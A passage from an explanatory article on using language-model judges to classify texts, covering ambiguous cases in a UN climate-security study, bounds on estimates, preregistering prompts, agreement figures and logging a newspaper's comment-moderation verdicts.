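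Nakamura and colleagues tried the method on a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue in the United Nations. They reviewed 200 of its 4,525 speech segments and classed 24 as ambiguous. In one segment, the speaker called climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not mention security institutions. Classifying such segments differently could reverse the direction of the estimated effect. Ordinary regression and design-based supervised learning both produced much more precise estimates, because both assigned every segment a single label.

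The bounds can be wide. If 12 per cent of texts are ambiguous, the range for a simple share is 12 points wide, however many texts there are. For comparisons, the extremes are also rather artificial. The newspaper would get +17 points only by counting every ambiguous opposition comment as toxic and every ambiguous government comment as harmless. An even-handed coder wouldn't do that, though a judge that reacts to party names might do something close to it. The bounds will be too narrow, however, if the reviewer overlooks ambiguous texts.

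### What to report

Good reporting makes it harder to choose a prompt because of the result it gives. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and settings before the analysis and report the results from all of them. If a difference between the two groups of readers is significant in 11 of 12 registered set-ups, the exception matters little. If it is significant in only three, the full report shows that someone could have published just those three. Registration doesn't stop anyone from trying prompts beforehand, and agreement between set-ups is weaker evidence than it looks when their errors are correlated.

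Nakamura and colleagues ask for the full codebook and for figures on how well models agree with one another and with people. These figures should come from a random sample of the collection. The texts on which models disagreed are unusually hard, so figures based only on those would understate agreement across the whole collection.

Bellibatlu and colleagues publish each judge's repeat baseline and a log of every decision. A newspaper could keep a similar log at little cost, recording the prompt version beside each verdict. If a reader asks why the judge removed a comment on Tuesday that it had allowed on Monday, the editor can rerun both versions of the prompt to check whether the new wording changed the verdict.
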